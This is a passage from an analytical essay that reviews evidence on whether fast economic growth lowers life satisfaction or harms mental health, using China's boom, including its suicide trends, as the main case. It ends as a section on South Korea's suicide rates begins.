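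The same coefficients can be applied to the earlier example of two countries that go from $5,000 to $20,000 per person, one growing by 7 percent a year and the other by 3.5 percent. When the faster country reaches $20,000, its people are about 0.2 points less satisfied than people in the slower country will be when they reach it, so there is a speed effect at the same income. But if the two countries are compared in the same year, the slower one is never ahead. When the faster country reaches $20,000, the slower one has only about $10,000 per person, and its people are about 0.3 points less satisfied. After 40 years both countries have $20,000, but the faster one stopped growing two decades earlier and growth no longer lowers its satisfaction, so its people are about 0.2 points more satisfied.

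This holds whether the slope reflects disruption or a poorer past, because the equation is the same either way. But what a government could do about the 0.2 points depends on the cause. If the cause is disruption, better help for people who lose jobs or homes might recover some of the lost satisfaction. If people are less satisfied because they have had less time to build up savings and public services, such help would do little, and slower growth would only delay the build-up.

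### Following the same countries over time

Another approach is to compare each country with itself in earlier years. A country's culture, climate and distant history stay the same from one survey to the next, so they cannot distort the comparison.

Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Growth in Income and Subjective Well-Being Over Time*, did this with six international surveys covering 159 countries. They found that satisfaction rises as a country's GDP grows, by roughly as much as one would expect from the gap between rich and poor countries. Across all six surveys, a doubling of income went with a rise of about 0.23 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers within a country. In the World Values Survey, the link between income and satisfaction was slightly stronger over time than across countries, but in the Eurobarometer, a survey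 of the European Union, it was only about a sixth as strong over time as across countries.

They also offered a reason why others had found no link. In the World Values Survey, 94 percent of the variation in income is between countries. Less than 6 percent is within countries over time, and about two-thirds of that is common to all countries. That leaves only 2 percent to test whether satisfaction rises more in countries that grow more than others. With so little variation, many earlier estimates were consistent with both no effect and an effect as large as the one between rich and poor countries.

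Sacks and colleagues tried to allow for O'Connor's likely objection that only long-run trends count. When they smoothed out the business cycle, most of their estimates changed little, but the one from the Gallup World Poll, which covered only about six years, fell by half and was no longer significant. They also compared surveys many years apart and found a positive link in five of six comparisons, though the longest, from the early 1980s to the mid-2000s, included only 16 countries. O'Connor can also point to exceptions. Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while life satisfaction fell, India grew quickly without becoming more satisfied, and China's satisfaction fell before it recovered.

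This dispute is about whether growth brings a net gain, and long-run trends are poorly suited to detecting harm from the speed of growth. If a country grows by 7 percent every year for 30 years, and the strain of growing that fast lowers its satisfaction rating by 0.3 points, the loss is present in both the first survey and the last, so it doesn't affect the trend between them. It would affect the trend only if the strain got worse from year to year or the pace of growth changed.

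In Gluzmann's comparisons within countries, people were more satisfied when their country had grown faster than was usual for it, even after he adjusted for their present income. One extra percentage point of growth a year over the previous decade went with a satisfaction rating about 0.1 points higher. This is the opposite of unhappy growth, and it fits the idea that people judge their income against what they used to have.

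Gluzmann also found that in the countries surveyed around 2006, when the paradox was clearest, satisfaction had risen more where the economy had grown more. So although people in fast-growing countries were less satisfied than others at the same income, they were becoming more satisfied. He found the same in the Gallup data when he compared people's current position on the ladder with where they remembered being five years before. However, people may remember the past as worse than it felt if they know that the economy has since improved.

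### Shrinking hurts more than growing helps

Most of these estimates assume that a rise in growth from 6 to 7 percent affects people as much as a slowing of decline from 4 to 3 percent. *The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth* (De Neve, Ward and colleagues, 2017) instead estimates the effects of growth and decline separately. It compares countries or states with themselves over time, using the Gallup World Poll for 2005 to 2013, four decades of the Eurobarometer, and a health survey of 2.3 million Americans.

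They concluded that life satisfaction is more than twice as sensitive to negative growth as to positive growth. In the Gallup data, a 10 percent fall in GDP per person went with a drop of about 0.3 points on the ladder, while a 10 percent rise went with a gain of 0.05 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The imbalance was about as large in Europe, and it remained when they left out 2007 to 2009, so the Great Recession alone does not explain it. It was weaker in the American data, where decline had about one and a half times the effect of growth, but became clearer when they allowed for a three-month delay.

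Loss aversion predicts this pattern, but unemployment explains part of it. When De Neve and colleagues adjusted the Gallup estimates for unemployment and inflation, the effect of a shrinking economy fell by about a third. Some of the rest could come from people who keep their jobs but fear losing them, or who cut their spending in case things get worse.

The asymmetry may also help explain the Easterlin paradox, since a short recession could undo the gains in happiness from several years of growth. A 10 percent fall in GDP in one year is associated with about as large a loss of satisfaction as the one estimated in the 2019 comparison for 15 years of growth at 7 percent instead of 2 percent. Including a few collapsing economies in a comparison of fast and slow growth can therefore make growth look much better for people than it is, as may have happened with the surveys of the 1990s.

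De Neve and colleagues also test more directly whether fast growth is unpleasant, by separating growth from decline. In the Gallup data, faster positive growth did not go with lower satisfaction at the same level of income. The estimate was slightly positive, and within its margin of error, a year of 7 percent growth instead of 2 percent could lower the average rating by only about 0.02 points at most.

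Reports of daily emotions follow the same pattern. When GDP fell by 10 percent, the share of people who said they had felt a lot of stress the day before rose by about 3 percentage points, and worry rose by a similar amount. When GDP grew, neither changed by more than chance could explain. If living through a boom were stressful for most people, more of them should have reported stress.

These estimates compare years of faster and slower growth within the same country, so they would miss a strain that takes a decade to build up, or that people feel constantly in a country that always grows fast. They are also national averages, which might not change if a boom made most people a little happier but made a small group who lost their trade or their village much less happy.

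## Why did life satisfaction in China not rise while consumption quadrupled?

Between 1990 and 2009, China's GDP per person grew by about 8 percent a year, and consumption per person at least quadrupled. Yet surveys suggest that people were no more satisfied with their lives in 2009 than in 1990, and were clearly less satisfied for several years in between. Graham calls this a progress paradox in *Happiness and health in China*. Fast growth is one possible cause, but the government was also dismantling a system of guaranteed jobs, health care and pensions in those years. Growth, layoffs and the loss of protection did not all speed up and slow down together, so their timing can help separate their effects.

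### A fall and a partial recovery

Easterlin, Morgan and colleagues (2012), in *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010*, gathered six series of results from five survey organisations. The surveys used different questions and scales, so the researchers checked whether the series moved in the same direction instead of pooling them. Life satisfaction followed a U-shaped pattern. It was higher in the 1990s than between 2000 and 2005 in every series that began before 2000, and it rose after 2005 in all but one of the six.

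Only the World Values Survey goes back to 1990. On its scale from 1 to 10, average life satisfaction fell from 7.29 that year to 6.53 in 2001, then rose to 6.76 in 2007. *Growth and Happiness in China, 1990-2015* (Easterlin, Wang and Wang, 2017) adds a figure of 6.85 for 2012, still significantly below the 1990 level. Differences between rich and poor countries suggest that a fourfold rise in income should have raised satisfaction by 0.6 to 1 point. So by 2012 average satisfaction was at least a point lower than would be expected from China's growth.

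Life satisfaction fell most among the poor. In 1990, 68 percent of the richest third and 65 percent of the poorest third rated their life satisfaction at 7 or more. By 2007, the share had risen to 71 percent among the richest third and fallen to 42 percent among the poorest, even though incomes had grown at every level.

### Jobs for life, and their end

In 1990 most urban workers had effectively permanent jobs with state-owned enterprises. Their employers also provided subsidised food and housing, health care, child care and a pension, and found jobs for workers' grown children. People called this arrangement the "iron rice bowl". It gave workers security, but many enterprises were inefficient and lost money.

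In 1994 the government began restructuring the economy by investing heavily in the largest and most productive enterprises and letting go of the small ones, which employed many people relative to their output. As a result, output could grow quickly while jobs disappeared. Between 1992–93 and 2004, about 50 million of the 78 million workers in state enterprises lost their jobs, and urban collectives laid off another 20 million. Urban unemployment rose from 4 percent in 1995 to over 10 percent in 2002.

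People who lost their jobs also lost the benefits that came with them. Between 1995 and 2002, pension coverage among urban people of retirement age fell from 99.5 to 80 percent, and health coverage among urban adults fell from 75 to 56 percent. Workers who found new jobs in private firms usually didn't get the old benefits, and those who kept state jobs lost the guarantee.

From 2004 the government cut state jobs much more slowly, and new urban jobs began to outnumber the losses. The government also started to rebuild the safety net, and by 2013 health coverage had reached 92 percent. The poorest third's average satisfaction rose from 5.53 in 2007 to 6.46 in 2012, still below its 1990 level of 7.12.

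The rise in unemployment alone is far too small to explain the slump. Unemployed people in the Gallup data were 0.45 points less satisfied than others, so the rise of about six percentage points would lower average satisfaction by less than 0.03 points. Satisfaction fell by 0.76 points. Easterlin and colleagues can be right only if the layoffs and lost benefits also hurt a great many people who still had work.

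In 2002, 48 percent of people surveyed in China by the Pew Research Center called the state of the economy somewhat bad or very bad. Only 14 percent did in 2007, and 7 percent in 2010. GDP per person grew faster in 2002 than in 2010, so people seem to have been judging the economy by something other than its growth, and the job market is a likely candidate.

The losses were also greatest among people who would have found it hardest to start again. People born between 1946 and 1960 were in mid-career when the layoffs came, and their average satisfaction fell from 7.40 in 1990 to 6.38 in 2001. By 2002 fewer than 70 percent of them had jobs, and employers had forced 21 percent into early retirement. Satisfaction fell only slightly among people who were in their twenties in 1990. Over a third of them had completed college by 2002, compared with 11 to 15 percent of the older groups. Unemployment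 that year was 3.8 percent among college graduates and 18.5 percent among people with no more than primary schooling. This is what we would expect from Polanyi's account, since the losses were concentrated among the people for whom adjustment was slowest.

Easterlin and colleagues also point to the formerly communist countries of Europe, where output collapsed and satisfaction fell by an amount similar to that in China. China also had job losses and weaker safety nets, but its output did not slump.

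### Comparisons with richer people

Brockmann, Delhey and colleagues (2009), in *The China puzzle*, instead attribute the fall in life satisfaction in the 1990s to relative income. Top incomes grew so much faster than the rest that they pulled up the average, and most Chinese people ended up further below it. Brockmann and colleagues call these people "frustrated achievers" because they were earning more but falling behind relative to the average.

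Bates (2009), in *The Chinese are becoming wealthier, so why aren't they happier?*, objected that high earners also became less satisfied during that decade. That apparent decline may be due to who was surveyed. The 2001 round of the World Values Survey left out the most and least educated people, so it probably missed many of those who had gained most. The 1995 and 2007 rounds included these groups, and in both rounds the richest third were more satisfied than in 1990.

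The recovery in satisfaction is harder to explain this way. Knight's *Economic growth and the human lot* reports that China's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, rose from 0.40 in 1988 to 0.48 in 2007. By then satisfaction had already been rising for several years. Between 2007 and 2012 the gap in satisfaction between the richest and poorest thirds fell from 2 points to 1, although Easterlin, Wang and Wang found that income inequality had increased since 2000. Knight thinks both explanations could be right. Comparisons with others may have cancelled out the benefit of higher incomes over the whole period, while insecurity accounts for the low point in the middle.

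People who moved from villages to cities show more closely how comparisons work. *Great Expectations?* (Knight and Gunatilaka, 2007) used a 2002 national survey that measured happiness on a scale from 0 to 4. Migrants who had settled in cities averaged about 2.4 and people in the countryside 2.7, even though the migrants' income per head was 2.4 times as high. The migrants had been in the city for seven and a half years on average, so the gap didn't come from a hard first year. They also didn't regret the move. When asked which kind of place gave greater happiness, 56 percent said the city and only 3 percent the countryside.

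Knight and Gunatilaka think the migrants' standards had changed. At the same income, migrants were less happy in provinces where city residents earned more, but the typical income in the province they had left made no difference. The migrants seem to have started comparing themselves with city residents, who were much richer, instead of with villagers. Other causes are possible. Migrants with a child still in the village were less happy, and unhappy people may have been more likely to leave.

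Even so, migration can explain very little of the national slump. Over 100 million people had moved, or about 8 percent of the population. If moving had made each of them 0.4 points less happy, the national average would have fallen by about 0.03 points. The fall in the World Values Survey up to 2001 is equivalent to about 0.34 points on the same scale. If changing comparisons explain the slump, people who did not move must also have raised their standards.

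### Doubts about the early surveys

The left side of the U depends heavily on a single survey in 1990. Of the 35 countries in it with income data, China ranked 33rd in GDP per person but a surprising 18th in life satisfaction, just below most of the developed countries. According to the IHSN survey catalogue, the interviews took place between July and December 1990, the year after the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests. The economics blog Conversable Economist suggests that poorer people may have told interviewers they were satisfied because they thought the government might be listening. If so, some of the later fall would only show that people had become more willing to complain.

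Easterlin and colleagues defend the 1990 figure by pointing out that it is almost identical to the average of 7.26 in early data from the Soviet Union, which had a similar system of guaranteed work. They also argue that the survey can't have reached an unusually contented part of the population, because every group in the sample, whatever its income, education or occupation, averaged over 7. But fear could explain both facts equally well, since every group would score high if people in both countries felt that they had to give a safe answer.

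The same survey also asked people how happy they were. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Appleton & Song (2008)* gives averages of 2.87 in 1990, 3.03 in 1995 and 2.86 in 2000. Average happiness therefore rose when satisfaction first fell, and ended the decade almost where it began. Over the same decade, the share of people who called themselves very happy dropped from 28 to 12 percent, according to figures that Bates quotes. The average could have stayed level despite that drop only if there were also fewer unhappy people in 2000 than in 1990.

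Most of the early samples overrepresented cities, though the growth was also mostly in cities. The surveys probably also missed many migrants, who made up a growing share of the city population. Because migrants were less satisfied than people born in the city, including more of them would probably have made the long-run trend look worse.

An explanation centred on state jobs does not fit the countryside well, because few villagers ever had one. In *The Puzzle of Falling Happiness despite Rising Income in Rural China*, Knight, Ma and Gunatilaka (2022) found that rural happiness also fell while incomes rose quickly. Other surveys show different trends. In the Gallup World Poll, rural people's average rating on the Cantril ladder rose from 4.41 in 2006 to 4.98 in 2015.

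### What has happened since

The newest figures are much more favourable. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, gives China an average of 6.07 on the ladder for 2023 to 2025. That is roughly 1.4 points above the 2006 to 2010 average of about 4.67, one of the largest gains in the world. China ranks 65th of 147 countries. It was 68th in 2025 and 60th in 2024 (Onmanorama, 2026), but these changes mean little because the margin of error for the latest rank runs from 61st to 80th.

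Chinese surveys also show an improvement, though its timing varies. In the Chinese General Social Survey, average happiness on a scale from 1 to 5 rose from 3.41 in 2005 to 3.78 in 2010, then hardly changed, reaching 3.87 in 2015, according to *How Does Inequality Affect the Residents' Subjective Well-Being*. *Subjective well-being in China's changing society*, which uses the China Household Finance Survey, reports rising wellbeing and suggests that earlier pessimism "may be misplaced". In the China Family Panel Studies, which interview many of the same people every two years, satisfaction averaged 3.64 out of 5 across the rounds from 2010 to 2018, with only about 12 percent of answers below the midpoint, according to *Vanishing Happiness*. That paper does not give figures for each year.

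Life satisfaction in China has probably passed its 1990 level by now, though none of the surveys used here tracks it over the whole period. In 2012 the World Values Survey average was 0.44 points below its 1990 level. The ladder rating has risen by about one point since then. The two questions differ, but a rise in satisfaction about half as large would have closed the gap, which would mean that people took about a generation to become more satisfied than they were in 1990.

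### Growth, layoffs or lost protection?

If fast growth caused the slump, satisfaction should have fallen most when growth was fastest. The table divides the years at the World Values Survey dates and uses the GDP and unemployment figures that Easterlin, Wang and Wang collected. The 2012 unemployment figure comes from a different series, which was slightly lower than the main one in 2009.

| Period | Yearly growth in GDP per person | Urban unemployment | Average satisfaction |
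|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1995 | 7.6% | 3.9% → 4.0% | 7.29 → 6.83 |
| 1995–2001 | 4.2% | 4.0% → 8.2% | 6.83 → 6.53 |
| 2001–2007 | 10.1% | 8.2% → 8.1%, after a peak of 10.4% | 6.53 → 6.76 |
| 2007–2012 | 6.9% | 8.1% → 5.3% | 6.76 → 6.85 |

The speed of growth poorly explains the trend in China's life satisfaction. Satisfaction kept falling when growth slowed in the late 1990s, and it began to recover during the fastest growth of the period.

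Yearly surveys of city residents by Horizon, a Chinese polling firm, show a similar pattern. Average satisfaction on its 5-point scale fell from 3.69 in 1997 to 3.27 in 2000, while growth averaged only about 3 percent a year. Horizon changed its answer options around that time, but satisfaction measured with the old options alone still fell to 3.28 in 2001. From 2002 to 2007, growth averaged about 10 percent a year and satisfaction rose unevenly.

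Across the 13 years from 1997 to 2009, the Horizon score has a correlation of −0.56 with unemployment and −0.31 with growth in the same year. (A correlation of −1 means the two always move in exactly opposite directions, and 0 means they have no consistent link.) People tended to be slightly less satisfied in years of faster growth, but a link this weak could easily arise by chance. The correlation with growth shrinks to about −0.12 without 1998 and 2008, when the GDP series dips suddenly.

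Growth peaked at around 11 percent in the mid-2000s, when satisfaction was still close to its lowest, and the large gains on the ladder came as growth slowed to 6 or 7 percent. This timing is the one fact that seems to suggest speed did harm, but unemployment was falling and health insurance was spreading in those later years, and either could have produced the gains. Satisfaction had also stopped falling well before growth slowed.

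Unemployment fits the trend in life satisfaction after 1995 much better than growth does, but it doesn't explain the earlier decline. Satisfaction among the poorest third fell from 7.12 in 1990 to 5.89 in 1995, when unemployment was still about 4 percent and almost every urban retiree had a pension. About three-quarters of this group's decline between 1990 and 2007 came before layoffs had pushed up unemployment.

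Lost health coverage might explain some of this early fall. By 1995 only 62 percent of the least educated city residents were covered. Easterlin, Wang and Wang assume that nearly everyone was in 1988, though no survey asked. But the poorest third rated their own health exactly the same in 1995 as in 1990, while their satisfaction with their household finances fell from 5.73 to 4.90. The richest third's financial satisfaction rose from 6.34 to 7.25. This pattern looks more like the frustration that Brockmann and colleagues describe, or perhaps the effect of wages that lagged behind prices, as Olson feared.

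Fast growth could have contributed by widening income gaps so quickly. It is less likely to have strained everyone, because the richest third became more satisfied over the same five years. If people exaggerated their satisfaction in 1990, the early fall was smaller than reported.

Health coverage follows satisfaction most closely over the whole period, since it shrank in both periods when satisfaction fell and had recovered by 2013. Trust in other people also dipped and recovered, but matched satisfaction less closely. Easterlin, Wang and Wang report a correlation of 0.89 between health coverage and satisfaction, compared with −0.76 for unemployment and −0.46 for GDP per person (in logarithms). None of these is statistically significant, because there were only five rounds of the survey, and only four with figures for health coverage. With so few points, several of the 11 measures they tested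 could appear to match satisfaction by chance. The timing is good evidence against growth as the main cause, but weaker evidence for any particular alternative.

A useful comparison would be another country that grew fast but had no mass layoffs, and Vietnam is the natural candidate. Its people are now somewhat more satisfied than the Chinese, averaging 6.43 on the ladder. Helliwell and colleagues list both countries among the biggest gainers since 2006–2010, so a country can grow fast and become more satisfied at the same time. But the Gallup surveys began about twenty years after Vietnam's market reforms, too late to show whether satisfaction dipped in the early years as it did in China.

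We also can't tell from China's experience whether slower layoffs would have done less harm, because the whole country went through them at roughly the same time. State enterprises shed 64 percent of their workers in little more than a decade, which was faster than ordinary turnover could absorb. If 5 percent of workers had left by choice each year, as in the invented example of Polanyi's argument, cutting that many jobs without forcing anyone out would have taken about 20 years. Meanwhile, the government would have had to keep funding loss-making enterprises, and growth would probably have been slower. Workers might have minded the restructuring much less, even at the original pace, if they had kept their health care and pensions when they lost their jobs.

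## Did China's fast growth harm mental health?

The evidence on whether mental health in China got worse during the boom is mixed, and the slump in life satisfaction does not show that it did. Psychiatric hospitals admitted far more patients, and one study found more depressive symptoms in places that urbanised faster. But suicide fell by about two-thirds, although Durkheim expected it to rise in a boom. Some of these figures may reflect access to doctors or pesticides more than how people felt.

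### Who reported distress

Graham, Shaojie Zhou and Junyi Zhang partly blame the speed of China's transition for rising mental illness. They used a telephone survey of 45,188 people from 2011 and 2012, which asked whether people often felt tired, depressed, fractious or nervous. About 18 percent of rural respondents and 19 percent of urban respondents answered "frequently".

After adjusting for age, income, physical health and other differences, they found that distress was more common among city residents, educated people and those who got too little rest. It peaked around age 33. Most of these people are well placed to gain from growth, which is why Graham sees a paradox.

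The unadjusted results are less paradoxical: frequent distress was most common among people with no more than primary schooling, at 26 percent, compared with 23 percent of postgraduates and 16 percent of people who had finished senior high school. Poorer people also reported more distress than richer ones. Less educated people tend to be older and in worse physical health, and after adjusting for these differences, their distress rate is no longer unusually high. But if poverty made them ill and the illness caused their distress, adjusting for health hides part of poverty's effect on distress.

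Lack of rest had about eight times as strong a link with distress as living in a city. That link is partly circular, because the survey question counted tiredness as distress. The boom may still have harmed people through long working hours, but everyone surveyed lived in the same fast-growing country at the same time, so the survey can't show whether they would have been less distressed in a slower-growing one. The peak in distress in early adulthood isn't good evidence that the speed of growth was harmful either, since antidepressant use in the United States and Britain also rises towards middle age and then falls.

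### More illness or more treatment?

Admissions to psychiatric hospitals rose by 183 percent between 2002 and 2012, to 1.2 million a year. More people seeking help could explain this rise, even if mental illness did not become more common. In a large study from 2001 to 2005, 92 percent of people with mental disorders had never sought professional help. If the share who sought help had risen from 8 to 23 percent, and admissions had risen in proportion, that would account for the whole increase.

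Treatment did become easier to get. The government began a national programme for serious mental illness in 2004, and health insurance coverage was growing again after falling in the 1990s. In Brookings' *Why did the Chinese become less happy during their growth boom?*, Graham acknowledges that more people may have sought treatment and that no comparable figures exist from before the reforms.

Estimates of how many people are ill avoid this problem, but they are affected by population growth and ageing. Caixin's *过去30年，中国精神障碍患者增长近五成* (2026) reports that the number of people in China with mental disorders grew by nearly half between 1990 and 2023, and suggests that rapid urbanisation and growth may have added to psychological pressure. But the population grew by more than a fifth, so the increase per person was only about 20 percent. The population also aged, and adults have more of these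 disorders than young children.

Estimates from surveys that diagnose people directly vary too much to show a trend. In 2001–02 the World Health Organization estimated that 9.1 percent of people in Beijing and 4.3 percent in Shanghai had had a mental disorder in the past year. In a survey of four provinces in 2004–05, the figure was 17.5 percent for a single month. The rate of illness can hardly have doubled or quadrupled in three years, so most of the gap must come from differences in method and place.

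### Speed measured from space

In *How Dynamics of Urbanization Affect Physical and Mental Health in Urban China*, Chen, Chen, Landry and Davis (2014) made a rare attempt to measure the speed of change. They used satellite images of night-time light from 2000 to 2009 to estimate how urban each county was, how fast it was urbanising and whether the pace was increasing. They then compared these estimates with the health of 1,259 urban residents in 31 counties, using data from a 2011 national survey.

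People had more depressive symptoms in counties that were more urban, and in those where urbanisation was faster or accelerating. They rated their physical health worse in more urban counties but better where urbanisation was faster or accelerating, possibly because booming places attract healthy workers. If those newcomers also had fewer depressive symptoms, they would have lowered the average in fast-urbanising counties, so the true link with depression could be stronger than the reported one. But if moving made people lonely, the result may reflect how many residents had just arrived.

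The measure of speed has a problem, which some simple algebra shows. The method fits a curve to each county's light:

light = b0 + b1 × t + b2 × t²

Here t is the number of years since 2000. The study uses b1 as the speed, but this is only the slope at the start of the curve. The average slope over the nine years is b1 + 9 × b2. If one county has b1 = 1 and b2 = −0.1, and another has b1 = 0 and b2 = 0.1, the first counts as faster even though it brightened by an average of 0.1 units a year and the second by 0.9. The study's four example counties, A to D, have average slopes of about −0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.05, which rank them differently from their starting slopes.

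This matters most if speed is tested on its own. If the calculation also includes acceleration, the estimated effect of speed is the same with either measure, because when two counties have the same acceleration, one that starts one unit faster stays one unit faster every year. But the estimated effect of acceleration does change, and some of its apparent harm could be harm from faster growth over the whole period.

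A more serious problem is that the study can't separate the speed of urbanisation from its size. The satellite data cover the same nine years everywhere, so a county that urbanised twice as fast also changed twice as much. The study also estimates the effects of three related features of a place from only 31 counties, and it measured symptoms only once. The result is a reason to take a speed effect seriously, but it is weak evidence that the same urbanisation spread over twenty years would have done less harm.

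### Are cities bad for mental health?

If urban life is depressing, fast urbanisation could do harm just by moving people into cities sooner. *Urbanization and Mental Health in China* (Chen, Chen and Landry, 2015) reports evidence for this from the same 2011 survey. Each doubling of a county's population density went with a score about 1 point higher on a short version of the CES-D, which runs from 0 to 24. The average score was 6.1, so this is a large difference. People whose household registration was in another county had no more symptoms than locals, which suggests that newcomers' loneliness was not the main reason.

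In a much larger survey, by contrast, people had slightly fewer depressive symptoms where more of the population was urban. *The relationship between urbanization and depression in China* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2018) covered 20,861 people in 158 prefectures, which usually include a city and the countryside around it. Where the urban share was 20 percentage points higher, the average symptom score was only 0.15 points lower on a scale from 0 to 60.

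The two findings are compatible. Chen, Chen and Landry interviewed only urban residents, so they compared crowded places with less crowded ones, whereas Wang and colleagues also included villages. Moving from a village to a town might improve people's mental health, even if a small town is better for it than a crowded city.

Wang and colleagues also found some of the damage Olson worried about. In more urban prefectures, neighbours trusted and helped one another less and belonged to fewer local groups. When the researchers compared places with equally strong neighbourhood ties, the estimated benefit of urbanisation was more than twice as large. Weaker ties therefore seem to cancel over half of the benefit people would otherwise gain, though the estimates are imprecise.

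At the same household income, people had fewer depressive symptoms in neighbourhoods where average income was higher, so comparisons with richer neighbours do not seem to have made people depressed. Hirschman and Rothschild's tunnel effect could explain this, but so could better clinics and safer streets.

### The fall in suicide

In the late 1990s China had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, at about 23 per 100,000 people a year. By 2017 the rate had fallen to between 7 and 9, depending on the source. *The long-term changing patterns of suicide mortality in China* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2024) tracks suicide rates from 1987 to 2020 using death registrations. The rates in the table are per 100,000 and adjusted for age.

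| Group | 1987 | 2020 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural women | 33.96 | 4.44 | 87% |
| Rural men | 27.03 | 6.89 | 75% |
| Urban women | 12.89 | 2.84 | 78% |
| Urban men | 7.51 | 4.20 | 44% |

Suicide fell most steeply among young rural women. Their rate dropped from 37.8 per 100,000 in the late 1990s to about 3 in 2011, according to Quartz's *China’s suicide rate has plummeted because of urbanization*. These records don't show the rise in suicide that Graham describes as accompanying a fall in life satisfaction.

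The fall in China's suicide rate is too large and lasted too long to be explained by errors in the records. Families and officials sometimes hide suicides, and the rural rate fell most sharply between 2001 and 2005, by almost 19 percent a year, just when China changed how it classified causes of death. Excluding those four years, the declines before and after them still add up to about 60 percent. Wu and colleagues also tried to correct for suicides recorded as accidents, such as drownings and poisonings, and the trend hardly changed.

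The timing of the fall in suicide is less certain. Zhang, Lyu and Lamis (2022), in *Economic Development and Gender Ratio Change in Chinese Suicide Rates (1990–2017)*, used a different set of estimates, in which the sharpest fall came between 1995 and 2000. The women's rate dropped from 21.5 to 13.4, while life satisfaction was also falling. Economic growth was relatively slow then and much faster from 2001 to 2005, so the two sources differ on whether suicide fell most in slower or faster years. The national rate did not rise in either source when growth sped up.

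Wu and colleagues found that the suicide rate in China's cities was unusually high for a time after 2002, even when they smoothed over the change in classification. Urban unemployment peaked in 2002 after mass layoffs, so restructuring may have caused some of those deaths. However, the urban rate had no statistically significant turning point, and it fell by about 3 percent a year over the whole period.

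### Why suicide fell

Migration to cities is one explanation for the decline in suicide, since the urban rate was about a third of the rural rate in 1987. The urban share of the population rose from 26 percent in 1990 to 56 percent in 2015, according to *Temporal Trends of Suicide Mortality in Mainland China*. If rural and urban rates had stayed at their 1987 levels, this shift would have lowered the national rate from about 25 to about 19 per 100,000. At the 2020 rates, the national rate would be between 4 and 5. The shift alone therefore accounts for less than a third of the decline, and the rest came from falling rates in both villages and cities.

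Migration may have had a larger effect than this if the people who left were those most at risk. Zhang and colleagues argue that young rural women gained the freedom to study, take jobs and live away from home, and that older ideas about marriage and obedience lost influence. Quartz adds that migrants faced less pressure from their families. In provinces where GDP per person grew more, women's suicide rates tended to fall further relative to men's. But the largest shifts were in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, which differ from the rest of China in many ways besides growth.

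Suicide among elderly people in China fell by 61 percent between 1987 and 2014, and *Elderly suicide trends in the context of transforming China, 1987–2014* suggests that money from children working in cities helped. Rural health insurance, introduced in 2003, and the end of the farm tax in 2006 may have helped too. Loneliness could still have increased while suicide fell.

Pesticides make it harder to infer mental health from suicide rates. About 62 percent of suicides in the late 1990s involved swallowing them, according to *Banning highly hazardous pesticides saves the lives of young people*. *Relationship of the high proportion of suicidal acts involving ingestion of pesticides* reports that rural women attempted suicide no more often than women elsewhere, at about 82 suicidal acts per 100,000 a year. But about 10 percent of their medically serious attempts were fatal, compared with 1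 to 5 percent in rich countries. At 10 percent, 82 attempts would cause about 8 deaths, compared with fewer than 2 at 2 percent. A woman who moved to a city, with no pesticides at home and a hospital nearby, was much more likely to survive an attempt even if she was just as unhappy.

The government also banned the most dangerous pesticides. *Impact of pesticide regulations on mortality from suicide by pesticide in China* found that suicides fell after a full ban on one group of pesticides in 2008 and again after a ban on liquid paraquat, a weedkiller, in 2016. Between 2006 and 2018 the rate of suicide by pesticide dropped from 6.5 to 2.6 per 100,000. These bans came too late to explain the large falls before 2006.

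If 62 percent of suicides in the late 1990s involved pesticides, they accounted for about 14 of the 23 deaths per 100,000 people, and other means for about 9. By 2017, pesticide deaths had fallen to roughly 3 per 100,000 and other suicides to between 4 and 6. Pesticide deaths therefore made up most of the decline, but suicide by other means also fell by a third to a half. The exact split is uncertain because the sources used different methods, but the fall in suicide by other means suggests that people were not merely surviving attempts more often.

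### Young people since 2017

The newest figures are worse for young people. Among city residents in their late teens, the suicide rate rose from 1.40 per 100,000 in 2017 to 3.34 in 2021, according to *Research on China’s adolescent mental health policies*. It also roughly doubled among those in their early twenties. Among children aged 5 to 14, the rate had risen by about 9 percent a year since 2010. The national rate kept falling over that decade because suicide declined among adults over 25.

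In a national survey published in May 2026, about 11 percent of school pupils gave answers that raised concern about their mental health. In Xinhua's *China fosters caring support networks to protect children's mental health* (2026), a UNICEF official blames academic pressure, bullying and online risks. Fast growth probably did not cause the problem directly, because the economy was growing more slowly than it had been when youth suicide was falling. The pandemic may explain part of the rise after 2019. Growth might have contributed indirectly if it raised parents' expectations of their children, but in that case the harm has lasted well beyond the years of fastest growth.

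### What this does to Durkheim's prediction

Under Durkheim's theory, China's boom, one of the fastest and longest on record, should have raised suicide, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that suicide fell. The role of pesticides in suicide deaths weakens this evidence against his theory, because deaths can fall without a fall in attempts, but the decline still does not support the theory.

A defender of Durkheim could point to a footnote in *Suicide* about deaths caused by too much regulation instead of too little, which gives childless married women as an example. Young wives in rural China fit that description, so a boom that loosened family control might save them while unsettling others. The figures partly fit this, because suicide fell least among urban men, who probably had the least family control to escape, but it did still fall among them. If booms can either raise or lower suicide,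 the theory also gives little reason to expect the speed of growth to cause harm in any particular country.

The figures also don't show that speed was harmless. Suicide might have fallen just as far in a slower boom, with less distress along the way. But a slower fall would also have meant more suicides in the meantime. If the drop from 23 to 7 per 100,000 had taken 40 years instead of 20, at a steady pace, a country of 1.3 billion people would have had about 2 million more suicides. If growth caused only a quarter of the drop, and slower growth had delayed only that part, the figure would be about 500,000.

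## Was it fast growth or the 1997 crisis that raised suicide in South Korea?

South Korea also grew very fast, but its suicide rate rose while China's fell, and it is now the highest in the OECD. Suicide stayed fairly low through the last years of fast growth, jumped in 1998 when a financial crisis shrank the economy, and then more than doubled between 2000 and 2011, after the crisis was over. The speed of the boom doesn't easily explain this timing, but the crisis explains the 1998 jump well. The later rise was steepest among old people, and the speed of economic change may be part of the cause there, because family support for elderly parents weakened before the country had pensions to replace it.

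### What happened when

Kwon, Chun and Cho (2009) report in *A closer look at the increase in suicide rates in South Korea* that national income per person rose about 60-fold between the 1970s and 2005, in dollars unadjusted for inflation. Official suicide figures by age and sex begin in 1983, about two decades into the boom, so they can't show whether suicide rose in its early years. The table gives suicides per 100,000 people under 80, adjusted for age.

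| Years | The economy | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–90 | Fast growth | 15.3 | 5.8 |
| 1991–95 | Fast growth | 15.0 | 6.5 |
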